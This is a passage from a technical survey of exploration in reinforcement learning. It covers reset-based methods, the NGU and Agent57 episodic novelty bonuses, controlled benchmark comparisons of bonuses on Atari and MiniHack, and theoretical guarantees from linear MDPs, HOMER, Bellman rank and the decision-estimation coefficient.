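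Resets are not essential in a tabular MDP, since E3 and R-max need only polynomially many steps without them. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) shows that resets matter more when the agent has to use function approximation. In its setting, called local simulator access, the agent may return during training to any state it has already seen, but the final policy has to work without resets, as in Go-Explore.

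The benefit comes from being able to repeat an action in exactly the same state. Suppose the agent wants to check whether a candidate value function g satisfies the Bellman equation. It can compare g(s, a) with the reward plus the value that g gives to the next state, but if the next state is random, the expected squared difference is

(Bellman error)² + variance of the next value

If an action leads with equal odds to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1, even the correct value function has a squared difference of 1/4. The same noise kept the curious agent tossing its coin. An agent that can reset can take the action K times from the same state and average the results, which reduces the variance to 1/(4K). Known algorithms that work without resets remove the noise another way, but they need a much richer set of candidate functions.

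With resets, the SimGolf algorithm requires only that the set of candidates contain Q∗ and that the environment have low coverability. Low coverability means that some fixed distribution over state-action pairs gives each pair a probability not much lower than any policy gives it. This condition holds in environments with a few hidden states that the agent controls and any amount of noise that it doesn't, such as leaves moving in a breeze. Mhammedi and colleagues are the first to show that such environments are learnable in their general form.

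SimGolf requires too much computation to be practical. A second algorithm, RVFS, runs efficiently but needs stronger assumptions about the environment and the value functions. Neither algorithm's guarantees apply to Go-Explore, whose archive and selection rules are quite different.

### Making familiar states new again

Another way to prevent detachment is to restore the bonus along the old path, which *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) does at the start of every episode. The memory of its agent, NGU, starts each episode empty and stores the features of every state the agent visits. The episodic bonus is approximately 1/√n, where n measures how many similar states are already in the memory. The features come from an inverse model, as in ICM.

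RND supplies a slower signal that lasts across episodes:

bonus = episodic bonus × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The multiplier α is 1 when the RND error is at or below average and larger when it is above average, so RND can raise the bonus but not reduce it. In the corridor example, the agent earns a bonus again in each new episode for all 50 familiar states in the west, so it has a reason to walk to the frontier no matter how often it has done so.

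If the bonus never fades, the agent always has to trade it off against the real reward. NGU therefore trains 32 policies in one network, each with a different weight on the bonus. One policy gives the bonus zero weight and so learns to maximize only the game's score.

After 35 billion frames, or about 18 years of continuous play, NGU averaged 8,400 on Pitfall!, a score no agent had reached without demonstrations, hand-designed features or resets. It crossed 14 rooms before its first reward. The same learner with RND alone scored about zero. On Private Eye, NGU scored 100,000 against 19,500 for RND alone. But both averaged 10,400 on Montezuma's Revenge, and NGU did worse on Venture, scoring 1,700 against 2,700. A version with a single policy and no RND had the highest average on Pitfall!, at 15,200, but with a spread of 9,400 over three runs. One suggested explanation is that the on-screen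 timer makes familiar rooms look new to RND.

NGU spends equal time on all 32 policies, although some games need far more exploration than others. Its successor, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), treats the choice of policy as a bandit problem. Each arm is a combination of a bonus weight and a discount factor, and the reward is the game score in the episode. The agent favours arms with high recent scores, so it can explore early and exploit later.

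Agent57 also uses separate networks for the value of the bonus and the value of the game's reward. This helped in a small test where an agent in an empty room gets a reward for touching a coin, which ends the episode. The agent should go straight to the coin to maximise reward, but avoid it and visit everything else to maximise novelty. A single network had trouble learning both policies when the bonus was large, and separate networks largely solved this.

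Agent57 was the first deep agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It passed the benchmark on 51 of them within 5 billion frames, but the last, Skiing, took 78 billion, or about 41 years of play. Ecoffet and colleagues object that Agent57's test conditions were easier than the usual standard and mostly deterministic, so its scores are not directly comparable with their own.

Later work reduced the number of frames needed to reach high scores. On Asterix, Agent57 scored about 2,800 after 1 billion frames and 763,000 after 90 billion. Its successor MEME, introduced in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), scored 862,000 after 200 million.

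### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent results on these games again use resets. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) explore without training a policy. Their algorithm, GowU, runs groups of game copies that take mostly random actions for a few steps at a time. Copies that lose a life restart from the state of the surviving copy with the highest score. If several are tied, as often happens when rewards are sparse, GowU picks the one with the largest RND error. When every copy in a group dies, each goes back to an earlier saved state.

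Robustification then produced average scores of 196,312 on Montezuma's Revenge, 101,972 on Pitfall! and 6,436 on Venture, without domain-knowledge cells. The games randomly repeated actions during exploration too, so GowU, unlike Go-Explore, did not rely on a deterministic game. Each exploration run took 400 to 600 million frames, and robustification took far more. Mhammedi and Cohan also switched off the timer in Pitfall! during exploration.

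Because GowU uses RND, its result bears on detachment and derailment. PPO trained with RND's error as a reward averaged 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge after nearly 2 billion frames. GowU instead used the error to choose which state to return to, and found routes worth 98,249 on average after 400 million frames. Its exploration failed without the error. The novelty signal was evidently good enough, and much of the difficulty lay in training a policy to follow it, although GowU also benefited from resets and from ranking states by score first.

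Other researchers have changed how the agent selects a state from the archive. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) adds a bonus for cells that border an enclosed region the agent has walked around but never entered. With this bonus, Go-Explore found the goal in 167 of 189 test worlds, up from 152, but its score did not change on Montezuma's Revenge, where such regions are rare. Carlson also describes Intelligent Go-Explore (Lu et al., 2025), which uses a foundation model to choose the archived state to return to and requires a model call for every decision.

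Without resets, the agent also has to consider whether it can reach the state it selects. *SUN* scores each possible goal g by V(s, g)/n(g), where n(g) is the number of visits to g and V is close to 1 if the agent can reach g quickly and 0 if it cannot reach g at all. A goal with V = 0.5 and 5 visits scores 0.1, while one with V = 0.9 and 90 visits scores 0.01. A state that the agent has seen once but cannot get back to scores zero, however new it is. If V drops below its initial value on the way, the agent picks another goal. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly sets goals on an explicit frontier, using estimates of the cost of reaching each one and of continuing from there.

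In robotics, *Venture* (2026) trains policies that act on camera images and written instructions, and it keeps rewarding novelty after the robot has solved a task. The bonus measures how unusual a state is compared with the recent average, so it shrinks as that state becomes familiar. The researchers set its weight so that the total bonus in an episode initially equals a tenth of the reward for one success. Over the next four rounds of training, the total was 4% to 5% of that reward. With poorly chosen starting values for the average, it grew to more than twice the reward for success, enough to make novelty more attractive than the task.

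Even an agent that keeps returning to the frontier may not learn from what it finds. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Christensen, 2026) studies tasks in which the current observation does not contain everything the agent needs to know. Episodic bonuses led agents to the rewarding states, but only agents with a suitable memory achieved higher returns from those visits.

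## What do controlled comparisons of the bonuses show?

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND scored more than twice as much in 2018 as pseudo-counts had in 2016. The RND agent also used a different learner and trained for about 20 times as many frames, so its higher score may not come entirely from a better measure of novelty. Papers also differ in whether the emulator repeats actions at random, whether the agent may restore saved states, and which games they report. To find out what a bonus contributes, an experimenter has to change only the bonus.

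### Four bonuses on one agent

In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues attached each bonus to the same learner, Rainbow. Rainbow is a deep Q-learning agent that combines several earlier improvements, including a replay memory that replays surprising experiences more often. They tested ICM, RND and pseudo-counts with both the CTS and PixelCNN density models. They compared these with epsilon-greedy exploration and with noisy networks, which add random noise to the network's weights. Each agent played 200 million frames in each of five runs, and the researchers tuned the bonuses only on Montezuma's Revenge, as was then usual.

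The longer version, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), covers 60 games. The table shows the average final scores it reports for the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues classed as hard-exploration games with sparse rewards.

| Game | Epsilon-greedy | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | RND | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
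| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 1,684 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,555 | 1,646 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −35.9 | −1.8 | −15.7 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses clearly help, but the oldest, CTS, does about as well as RND. CTS had already scored 5,119 after 100 million frames, compared with 3,439 in the original experiments. Much of the later improvement on this game could therefore have come from better learning algorithms.

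On five of the other six games, epsilon-greedy was on a par with the bonuses, and on Gravitar it beat them all. Two of the ties are uninformative, because every agent succeeded on Freeway and every agent failed on Pitfall!. Venture and Private Eye say more. In Burda and colleagues' experiments, PPO scored almost nothing on these games without RND, whereas Rainbow reached 1,592 and 26,039 with epsilon-greedy and a tenth of the frames. Ali Taïga and colleagues point out that these games got their label because an early deep Q-learner failed on them. They suggest that Rainbow's replay memory makes a bonus partly redundant, since the agent can learn from a rare success many times without having to repeat it. (The ranking on Private Eye is unreliable. PixelCNN's average there fell from 26,765 to 12,211 between 100 and 200 million frames.)

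Bonuses can also lower scores in games where exploration is easy, because they change what the agent is maximising. On Space Invaders, CTS scored 2,229 and epsilon-greedy scored 4,172. On Elevator Action, CTS scored 0 and epsilon-greedy scored 75,946. Across all 60 games, RND beat epsilon-greedy on 25 and CTS beat it on 18, though many of the differences are small. Noisy networks, which do not change the reward, beat epsilon-greedy on 44.

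Tuning on a single game might explain this, so the researchers retuned CTS and RND on five easier games. Scores on those games rose, but the bonuses still gave little benefit on most other games. For RND, the best weight on the bonus was the same as before.

### Was RND tested fairly?

The Rainbow experiments took only the prediction error from RND. Ali Taïga and colleagues acknowledge leaving out other techniques that were critical to RND's original score, such as separate value functions for the bonus and the game's reward, though they expect these techniques would help the other bonuses too. The original RND agent also trained for about ten times as many frames.

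Longer training alone changed the results little. When Ali Taïga and colleagues extended training to a billion frames, only RND improved its score on Montezuma's Revenge, and scores on most of the hard games levelled off or fell. But they kept the settings they had chosen for 200 million frames, and they note that tuning for the longer run would probably have helped. Their results are good evidence that RND's error is no better than an old pseudo-count when simply added to Rainbow's reward, but weaker evidence about the complete RND agent.

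Later work supports the complaint about missing parts. Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *RLeXplore*, tested eight bonuses with the same PPO agent, changing one implementation detail at a time. In Super Mario Bros., RND scored zero unless the agent normalised its observations with a running mean and standard deviation. In a maze with a sparse reward, agents that learned separate value functions for the task reward and the bonus did better than agents that learned one value function for their sum. On a small MiniGrid task in which the agent has to find a key and open a door, careful implementations of RND and ICM reached success rates of 82% and 83%, compared with the 0% and 20% reported in earlier work.

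Results also depend on the task. In Wahab and colleagues' tests on small classic problems, RND was competitive on RiverSwim, but it failed to learn MountainCar and did not find the best policy in most runs of DeepSea.

An agent that maximises its bonus perfectly may still explore badly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* constructs one simple environment in which this happens for particular count-based, prediction-error and information-gain rewards. The paper measures exploration by how well an agent's experience could substitute for the experience it would have had under other policies. For each of these rewards, some policy that maximises it scores lower on this measure than another available policy.

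### Levels that change every episode

Yuan and colleagues found that bonuses helped a lot when the agent trained in one fixed maze, where it never reached the goal without them. With 200 different mazes, the agent reached the goal half the time without a bonus, and adding bonuses helped little. Some of those mazes were easy, with the goal near the start, but changing the maze also makes the bonus itself less effective.

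Many newer test environments generate a new level for every episode. MiniGrid generates small grids of rooms, keys and doors, while MiniHack generates tasks built from NetHack, a dungeon game with monsters, magical objects and text messages. If the agent counts whole observations, almost everything in a detailed new level has a count of zero. If it counts positions instead, visits to the top left corner of earlier maps reduce the bonus for that corner in a new map.

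One remedy is to count visits within the current episode only, as NGU's episodic bonus does. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, combine such a count with a reward for changing something:

bonus = ‖φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)‖ / √nₑ(sₜ₊₁)

Here nₑ is the number of visits in this episode, and the features φ come from inverse and forward models like those in ICM. The distance between the old and new features stays large for an action such as opening a door, even after the agent learns to predict the result, whereas ICM's prediction error shrinks. Without the count, the agent could keep collecting the bonus forever by opening and closing the same door. On the hardest MiniGrid tasks in the RIDE paper's comparison, only RIDE succeeded; lifelong counts, ICM and RND all failed.

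NovelD, from 2021, rewards the agent for crossing the frontier:

bonus = max(e(sₜ₊₁) − c·e(sₜ), 0) if this is the first visit to sₜ₊₁ in the episode, and 0 otherwise

where e is the RND error and c is a constant. Suppose the error is 0.1 in familiar states and 1 in new ones, and c is 0.5. Stepping from a familiar state into a new one earns 0.95, going on to another new state earns 0.5, and stepping back earns nothing. *BeBold* (2020), which describes the same idea in terms of visit counts, argues that every route to the frontier then earns about the same bonus, whatever its length, so the agent pushes the frontier outwards more evenly than it does with RND.

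In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) removed the episodic count from RIDE, NovelD and a third method, and all three failed to learn on MiniGrid. The count stops being useful when every observation is unique. MiniHack's observations include a clock, so none repeats within an episode, and NovelD failed completely in the two tasks they examined. Counting only the agent's position solved one of these tasks and counting only the game's messages solved the other, but neither choice solved both.

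Their own method, E3B, needs no exact repeats. (The name is unrelated to Kearns and Singh's E3.) Its bonus is

φ(sₜ)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(sₜ), where C = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ

The sum runs over the earlier states of the episode, λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. PC-PG uses a similar expression for the states that its old policies reach, whereas E3B resets the matrix at the start of each episode. If every state has its own feature, the bonus is 1/(nₑ + λ), where nₑ counts earlier visits to the state in the episode. Otherwise, the bonus measures how far the state's feature vector points in a direction that the episode has not covered. With two features and λ = 0.1, suppose the agent has seen the vector (1, 0) three times. The bonus is then 1/3.1, or 0.32, for another (1, 0), 10 for (0, 1) and 6.5 for (0.6, 0.8).

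E3B learns its features with an inverse model, which is trained to predict the agent's action. The clock doesn't help with that prediction, so the features are unlikely to include it. When it was published, E3B had the best results on 16 MiniHack tasks, without hand-picked features.

### Episodic or lifelong novelty?

An episodic bonus also has a weakness, because it doesn't encourage the agent to try different places in different episodes. Suppose one of ten corridors ends in a reward, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one of them. Every corridor earns the same episodic bonus in every episode, so an agent that settles on one has a 10% chance of finding the reward. A lifelong, or global, bonus would shrink as the agent revisited the first corridor, so the agent would move on to another.

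*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) measured both effects in MiniHack. The global bonus was 1/√n, with n counted over all of training, and the episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit in an episode. The table gives the average reward over five runs. The best possible reward is about 1.

| Task | Number of maps | What the agent counts | Global | Episodic |
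|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms with lava walls | 1 | positions | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Rooms with lava walls | 3 | positions | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Rooms with lava walls | 10 | positions | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Rooms with lava walls | unlimited | positions | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Rooms with lava walls | unlimited | messages | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Corridors | 1 | positions | 0.96 | 0.10 |

With unlimited maps, the global bonus fails when it counts positions and succeeds when it counts messages. A message that a door has opened means progress in every map, while a given position may be next to the goal in one map and far from it in another. The researchers conclude that a global bonus works if the same features are valuable across episodes, and that an episodic bonus works if the agent can cover most of the feature space within one episode.

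This may also explain an apparent exception. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) found that a lifelong 1/√n bonus learned faster than ICM on four MiniGrid tasks, although three of them change every episode. Their agent saw only a small part of the grid, and such views probably recur across episodes. When they replaced the symbolic grid with colour images and counted hash codes, the bonus did poorly on most tasks.

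Multiplying the two bonuses gave results between 0.83 and 0.99 on the four tasks that Henaff and colleagues tried. On the 16 MiniHack tasks, E3B multiplied by the RND error did significantly better than E3B alone. Adding the two did not help, probably because the RND error shrinks during training until the episodic E3B bonus dominates the sum. The product is still a compromise between the two bonuses. It nearly matched RND on Montezuma's Revenge, where E3B alone did badly, and it beat RND but not E3B in Habitat, a simulator of realistic indoor spaces.

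### What the reward already teaches

These comparisons keep the learner fixed. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen varied it in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, combining E3B and NovelD with six network architectures, five of them with memory, in ten runs each. In one task, the agent has to find and remember an invisible path, because each step off the path sends it back to the start. E3B raised the success rate of one memory architecture from 17% to 63%, but that of another, the widely used GRU, only from 14% to 18%. In a second task, the agent has to find an object and remember it until it reaches a junction. E3B raised the GRU's success rate there from 50%, which is chance, to 92%. In a third, the agent has to repeat a sequence of symbols in reverse. The environment presents the symbols, so the agent has nothing to seek out, and the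 bonus had almost no effect.

The study then changed the reward in the invisible-path task. These are the success rates for an architecture called RetNet:

| Reward | No bonus | E3B |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 16% | 56% |
| Success, plus payment for progress along the path | 75% | 61% |
| Success, plus a small payment for re-entering known tiles | 7% | 55% |
| Success, minus a small penalty for each step off the path | 0% | 55% |

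Frequent rewards made the bonus unnecessary only when they rewarded the behavior the agent had to learn. The penalty works like the one for moving right in the deep-sea example. It leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agent learns to stay on safe tiles and never finds the path. NovelD also enabled the agent to find the path, although its bonus was only about 0.3 times the penalty.

The same distinction helps in judging a well-known success that used no novelty bonus. In *Nature* in 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that their agent DreamerV3 had learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on sequences the model generates. It relies on a small reward for random actions to keep exploring. The agent found diamonds within 100 million steps in every run, in worlds that changed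 each episode.

Getting a diamond requires a long chain of steps, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe, and the agent received a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones along the way, once per episode. Suppose random play had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting from each milestone to the next. With a reward only for the diamond, the agent would need about 10³⁶ episodes. With a reward at every milestone, it would need about 12,000 if it mastered each stage after one success. The researchers also made blocks break faster, because an agent acting at random rarely keeps hitting the same block long enough to break it.

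DreamerV3 therefore shows that a strong learner can connect rewards that are far apart by human standards, using little more than dithering to find each one. Other learners given the same milestones did not reach the diamond, so the quality of the learner mattered a great deal. The experiment did not test DreamerV3 with a novelty bonus, so we don't know whether one would have sped up learning. On the 20-state lock, where only the last action can earn a reward, DreamerV3's preference for random actions would give it about the same one-in-a-million chance of finding the reward in each episode as random play.

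## Which guarantees survive when states must be generalised?

Every tabular bound grows with the number of states, S, and matching lower bounds show that no algorithm can avoid this in an arbitrary MDP. If the states have nothing in common, an agent can learn about a state only by visiting it. An agent that receives images therefore needs some assumption that connects states, so that it can learn about one state from experience in others. Theorists have tried many such assumptions, and some that seem strong are still too weak to guarantee efficient learning.

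### E3 without a table

The first extension of E3 was for states made up of many variables. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Kearns and Koller, 1999) assumes that the next value of each variable depends on only a few of the current ones. A robot's next location, for example, may depend on its position, velocity and orientation, but not on what it is carrying. If there are 30 yes-or-no variables and each depends on three, the agent has to estimate 30 × 2³ = 240 probabilities for each action, although there are more than a billion states.

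The agent counts how often it has seen each variable change under each setting of the variables that affect it, instead of counting visits to states. A state becomes known when all the counts that apply to it are high enough, even if the agent has never visited it. The Explore or Exploit Lemma still holds, and the number of steps is polynomial in the number of probabilities.

The agent has to know in advance which variables affect which, and Kearns and Koller left learning this to future work. It also needs a planner that can handle so many states. The theorem assumes a subroutine that finds approximately optimal policies, and counts each call as one step of computation.

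*Exploration in Metric State Spaces* (Kakade, Kearns and Langford, 2003) instead assumes a distance between state-action pairs. If the agent has m experiences within distance α of a pair, it can predict that pair's outcome with an error of at most α, and the pair counts as known. Similarity has a definite meaning here, unlike in a pseudo-count, because nearby experience must predict what an action will do.

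The number of states drops out of the bound. In its place is the covering number N(α), roughly the number of neighbourhoods of radius α that it takes to cover all the pairs. In a maze where the agent can predict the effect of its actions anywhere it can see, this is the largest number of points that fit in the maze with no two in sight of each other. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of T steps, the agent stops after at most

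T·m·N(α)/(ε − α(T+1)) · ln(1/δ) + m·N(α)

actions. For 50 neighbourhoods, m = 5, T = 10, α = 0.001, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 84,000, whether the maze has a thousand positions or infinitely many. The final policy is within 0.122 of the best average reward, plus twice the planner's error. The planner is again an assumption. Kakade and colleagues point to one that works for any finite set of actions, but its cost grows exponentially with T.

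### Linear MDPs

Neither version of E3 comes with a planner that is efficient in general. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, gave the first algorithm for their setting that is efficient in both samples and computation, without a simulator or further assumptions. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has a vector φ(s, a) of d features, and

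P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′) and r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ

The agent knows φ but not μ or θ. Substituting these into the Bellman equation for a policy π, without discounting, gives

Q^π(s, a) = φ(s, a)·(θ + Σ μ(s′) V^π(s′))

The bracket doesn't depend on s or a, so every policy's values are linear in the features, and the agent has only d weights to find at each step of the episode.

The algorithm is called LSVI-UCB, for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last time step:

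1. For each past transition at this time step, it computes a target, which is the reward plus the highest estimated value in the next state.
2. It fits weights w to these targets by ridge regression.
3. It sets Q(s, a) to w·φ(s, a) plus a bonus, and cuts off anything above H, the length of the episode.

The agent then acts greedily. The bonus is

β √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) ), where Λ = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) φ(sᵢ, aᵢ)ᵀ

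and the sum runs over past visits at this time step. The name "elliptical bonus" comes from the shape of the region where it is constant.

A tabular MDP is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature, so φ(s, a) has a single 1 in that pair's position. Each visit then adds 1 to one entry on the diagonal of Λ, and that entry becomes n(s, a) + λ. Inverting a diagonal matrix inverts each entry, so the bonus is

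β/√(n(s, a) + λ)

This is the MBIE-EB bonus apart from λ, so the elliptical bonus generalises the count bonus. PC-PG and E3B use the elliptical bonus without the square root.

With other features, the bonus for an action also falls as the agent tries related actions. Suppose λ = 1 and the agent has tried each of two actions 100 times, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). A third, untried action has features (0.5, 0.5). The expression under the root is 0.25/101 + 0.25/101 = 1/202, so the third action gets the same bonus as an action tried about 200 times. This is justified in a linear MDP because the third action's next-state distribution is exactly the average of the other two. A pseudo-count can also be high for an unseen frame, but it has no transition model to justify it.

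The function μ can have infinitely many unknown values, so no finite amount of data is enough to learn the transition probabilities. LSVI-UCB needs only the average next value, and only for value functions that it might compute. A few parameters describe all of these functions, so the proof can cover them all at once. This deals with the problem that the agent computes its values and its estimates from the same data, but it requires a larger bonus, with β proportional to d·H.

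Ignoring logarithms, the regret over T total steps is at most of order √(d³H³T), regardless of the number of states or actions. In the tabular case, this bound is d√H times the best tabular bound, √(H²SAT), which is about 63 times for 20 state-action pairs and episodes of 10 steps. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) later reached the optimal rate up to logarithms, using a Bernstein-type bonus. Two other groups pointed out an error in how its first version built optimistic values, and the corrected version uses a construction from one of those groups.

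Real environments are at best approximately linear. If the transition probabilities and rewards are within ζ of a linear MDP, Jin and colleagues prove that the extra regret is at most of order ζdHT. With d = 20 and H = 10, that is 200ζ per step. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the guarantee is meaningful only if ζ is below about 0.005. The agent must also be given suitable features, and for images nobody knows them in advance.

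### Learning the states with HOMER

A Block MDP has a small number of hidden states, each of which can produce many observations, such as all the possible images of one room. No observation can come from two hidden states, so a perfect decoder from observations to states exists. The agent has to learn this decoder from observations of every hidden state, but it needs a decoder to reach all of those states.

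HOMER, the algorithm that Misra and colleagues introduced, gets around this by learning one time step at a time. Given a policy cover for step h − 1, it builds one for step h:

1. The agent follows a randomly chosen policy from the cover and then takes a random action a. It records the observation x before the action and the observation x′ after it.
2. It keeps about half of these transitions as they are. In the rest, it replaces x′ with the final observation of another transition, which makes them impostors.
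3. It trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from impostors. The classifier receives each observation only as one of N codes, and training determines which observations share a code.
4. For each code, it trains a policy to reach observations with that code at step h, and adds this policy to the cover.

If x comes from hidden state s and x′ from s′, the best possible classifier gives the transition a probability of being real equal to

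P(s′ | s, a)/(P(s′ | s, a) + ρ(s′))

where ρ(s′) is the overall frequency of s′ in the data. Suppose one action leads to a red room, the other leads to a blue room, and the agent takes each half the time. After the first action, an image of the red room is real with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, while an image of the blue room is certainly an impostor. The classifier needs different codes for the two rooms, but it gains nothing by separating two images of the same room.

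An autoencoder, which Tang and colleagues used for their hash codes, can encode noise instead of the hidden state. Suppose the first bit of an observation gives the hidden state and the other bits are coin flips. If the code has only one bit, storing a coin flip reduces the reconstruction error at least as much as storing the state. If one state is more common than the other, storing a coin flip reduces the error more, because the state bit is easier to guess without being stored.

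Misra and colleagues call two observations kinematically inseparable if every action leads from both to the same distribution over next observations, and if learning which of the two occurred never changes the probabilities of what came just before. Exploration requires only the second condition. When it holds, a policy that doubles the chance of reaching one observation also doubles the chance of reaching the other, so one policy per code is enough. In their counterexample, an inverse model merged states that did not meet this condition.

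With high probability, HOMER's cover includes, for each hidden state, a policy that reaches it at least half as often as any policy can. The agent can then use the cover to find a near-optimal policy for a given reward. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in N, A (the number of actions), H (the horizon) and 1/η, where η is the best achievable probability of reaching the least accessible state. The number of episodes grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate decoders and policies, and it does not depend on the number of possible observations.

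The exponents in the bound are so large that its first term, N⁸A⁴H/η³, is 80 trillion when N = A = H = 10 and η = 0.5. The theorem also assumes that the candidates include a suitable decoder and suitable policies, and that training finds the best ones, neither of which is guaranteed with neural networks.

### A lock that random search opens once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts

Misra and colleagues tested HOMER on a combination lock with 100 steps and ten actions. Each step has two good states, which usually have different correct actions. A correct action takes the agent to either of the next two good states with equal probability, so memorising a sequence of actions does not work. A wrong action leads to a dead state from which the agent cannot recover, but half the time it also gives a reward of 0.1. Completing the lock gives a reward of 1. The agent observes a vector of 128 numbers that encodes the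 state and the time step, mixed with random noise.

Random actions open this lock with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The table shows the longest lock on which each algorithm learned a policy with at least half the optimal value within 10 million episodes.

| Algorithm | Longest lock solved |
|---|---|
| PPO or A2C | 3 steps |
| PPO or A2C with RND | 25 steps |
| HOMER | 100 steps |

A2C is a policy-gradient method closely related to A3C. Without an exploration bonus, both learners learned to collect only the small reward. Adding the RND bonus helped a great deal, since random play would open a 25-step lock only once in 10²⁵ attempts. PCID, an earlier algorithm with a provable guarantee, failed at every lock length because the lock violates one of its assumptions.

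The lock's noisy observations come from only 299 hidden states, or about 3,000 state-action pairs, which is a small problem for a tabular algorithm. HOMER succeeded because it recovered those states. However, the environment satisfies the Block MDP assumption exactly, and a linear decoder was enough, so the result is weaker evidence about games like Montezuma's Revenge.

### One measure for many environments

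Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, proposed a single quantity, the Bellman rank, that is small in a wide range of learnable settings, including ones as different as tabular, linear and Block MDPs. Their agent starts with a set of candidate value functions. Suppose it follows some policy up to a given time step and then acts greedily on a candidate f. The average Bellman error is the average difference between the value f assigns at that step and the reward plus the value f assigns one step later. The Bellman rank is the rank of the matrix of these errors, which has one row per policy and one column per candidate. The rank is the smallest number of rows that can produce all the others by scaling and adding. It is at most S for a tabular MDP, d for a linear MDP and the number of hidden states for a Block MDP.

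The OLIVE algorithm picks the candidate value function that predicts the highest return and follows its greedy policy. If the real return is as high as predicted, OLIVE stops. Otherwise the candidate must have a Bellman error at some step, and OLIVE eliminates every candidate with a large average error at that step. Roughly, each failure adds a row to the matrix of Bellman errors that is not a linear combination of the earlier rows, so the matrix's rank limits the number of failures. With Bellman rank M and N candidates, OLIVE needs about M²H³A·log(N/δ)/ε² episodes.

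OLIVE is hard to run because it has to search through the candidates. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. The sample bound uses the natural logarithm of that number, which is a manageable 22 million or so, but no computer could try every setting. Jiang and colleagues call this computational problem OLIVE's biggest drawback.

Other families of functions are easy to learn because they have a small eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of points in which, for each new point, two candidate functions nearly agree on all the earlier points but differ clearly on the new one. For a table it is about the number of entries, and for linear functions about the number of features, up to logarithmic factors. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) applies this idea to Bellman errors averaged over the states that a policy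 reaches. The resulting measure is small for problems with low Bellman rank and for problems with low eluder dimension. The paper's algorithm, GOLF, keeps every candidate whose Bellman errors on past data are small and follows the most optimistic one. GOLF needs fewer samples than OLIVE but relies on a stronger assumption, completeness, which requires that applying the Bellman equation to any candidate gives a function that is also in the set. Here again, nobody knows how to find the most optimistic candidate efficiently in general.

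A small Bellman rank is sufficient for learning but not necessary. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduced the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), which comes with a lower bound as well as an algorithm. Let M̄ be the agent's current estimate of the environment. The agent chooses a probability distribution p over policies to minimise the largest value, over all candidate environments M, of

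E[ loss of π in M − c · D²(M, M̄; π) ], with π drawn from p

The loss is how far π falls short of the best policy for M. D is the Hellinger distance, which measures how easily data from π would distinguish M from M̄, and c sets the weight given to this information. The DEC is the value under the best choice of p. If it is small, the agent either loses little or collects data that would correct its estimate, whatever the true environment is. This is the same alternative as in E3's Explore or Exploit Lemma, written as an optimisation problem.

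The Estimation-to-Decisions algorithm updates M̄ and solves this problem again after every round. For a finite set of candidates, its regret over T rounds is roughly at most T·DEC + c·log(number of candidates). In a bandit with A arms, the DEC is of order A/c, and the best choice of c gives a regret bound of order √(AT·log(number of candidates)). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) stresses that the DEC both limits what any algorithm can achieve and determines how much Estimation-to-Decisions should explore.

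The upper and lower bounds do not match exactly. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) narrows the gap, but the term for estimation difficulty still appears only in the upper bound. The algorithm must also solve a minimax problem over all policies and environments in every round, which is feasible only in special cases.

### Good features are not enough

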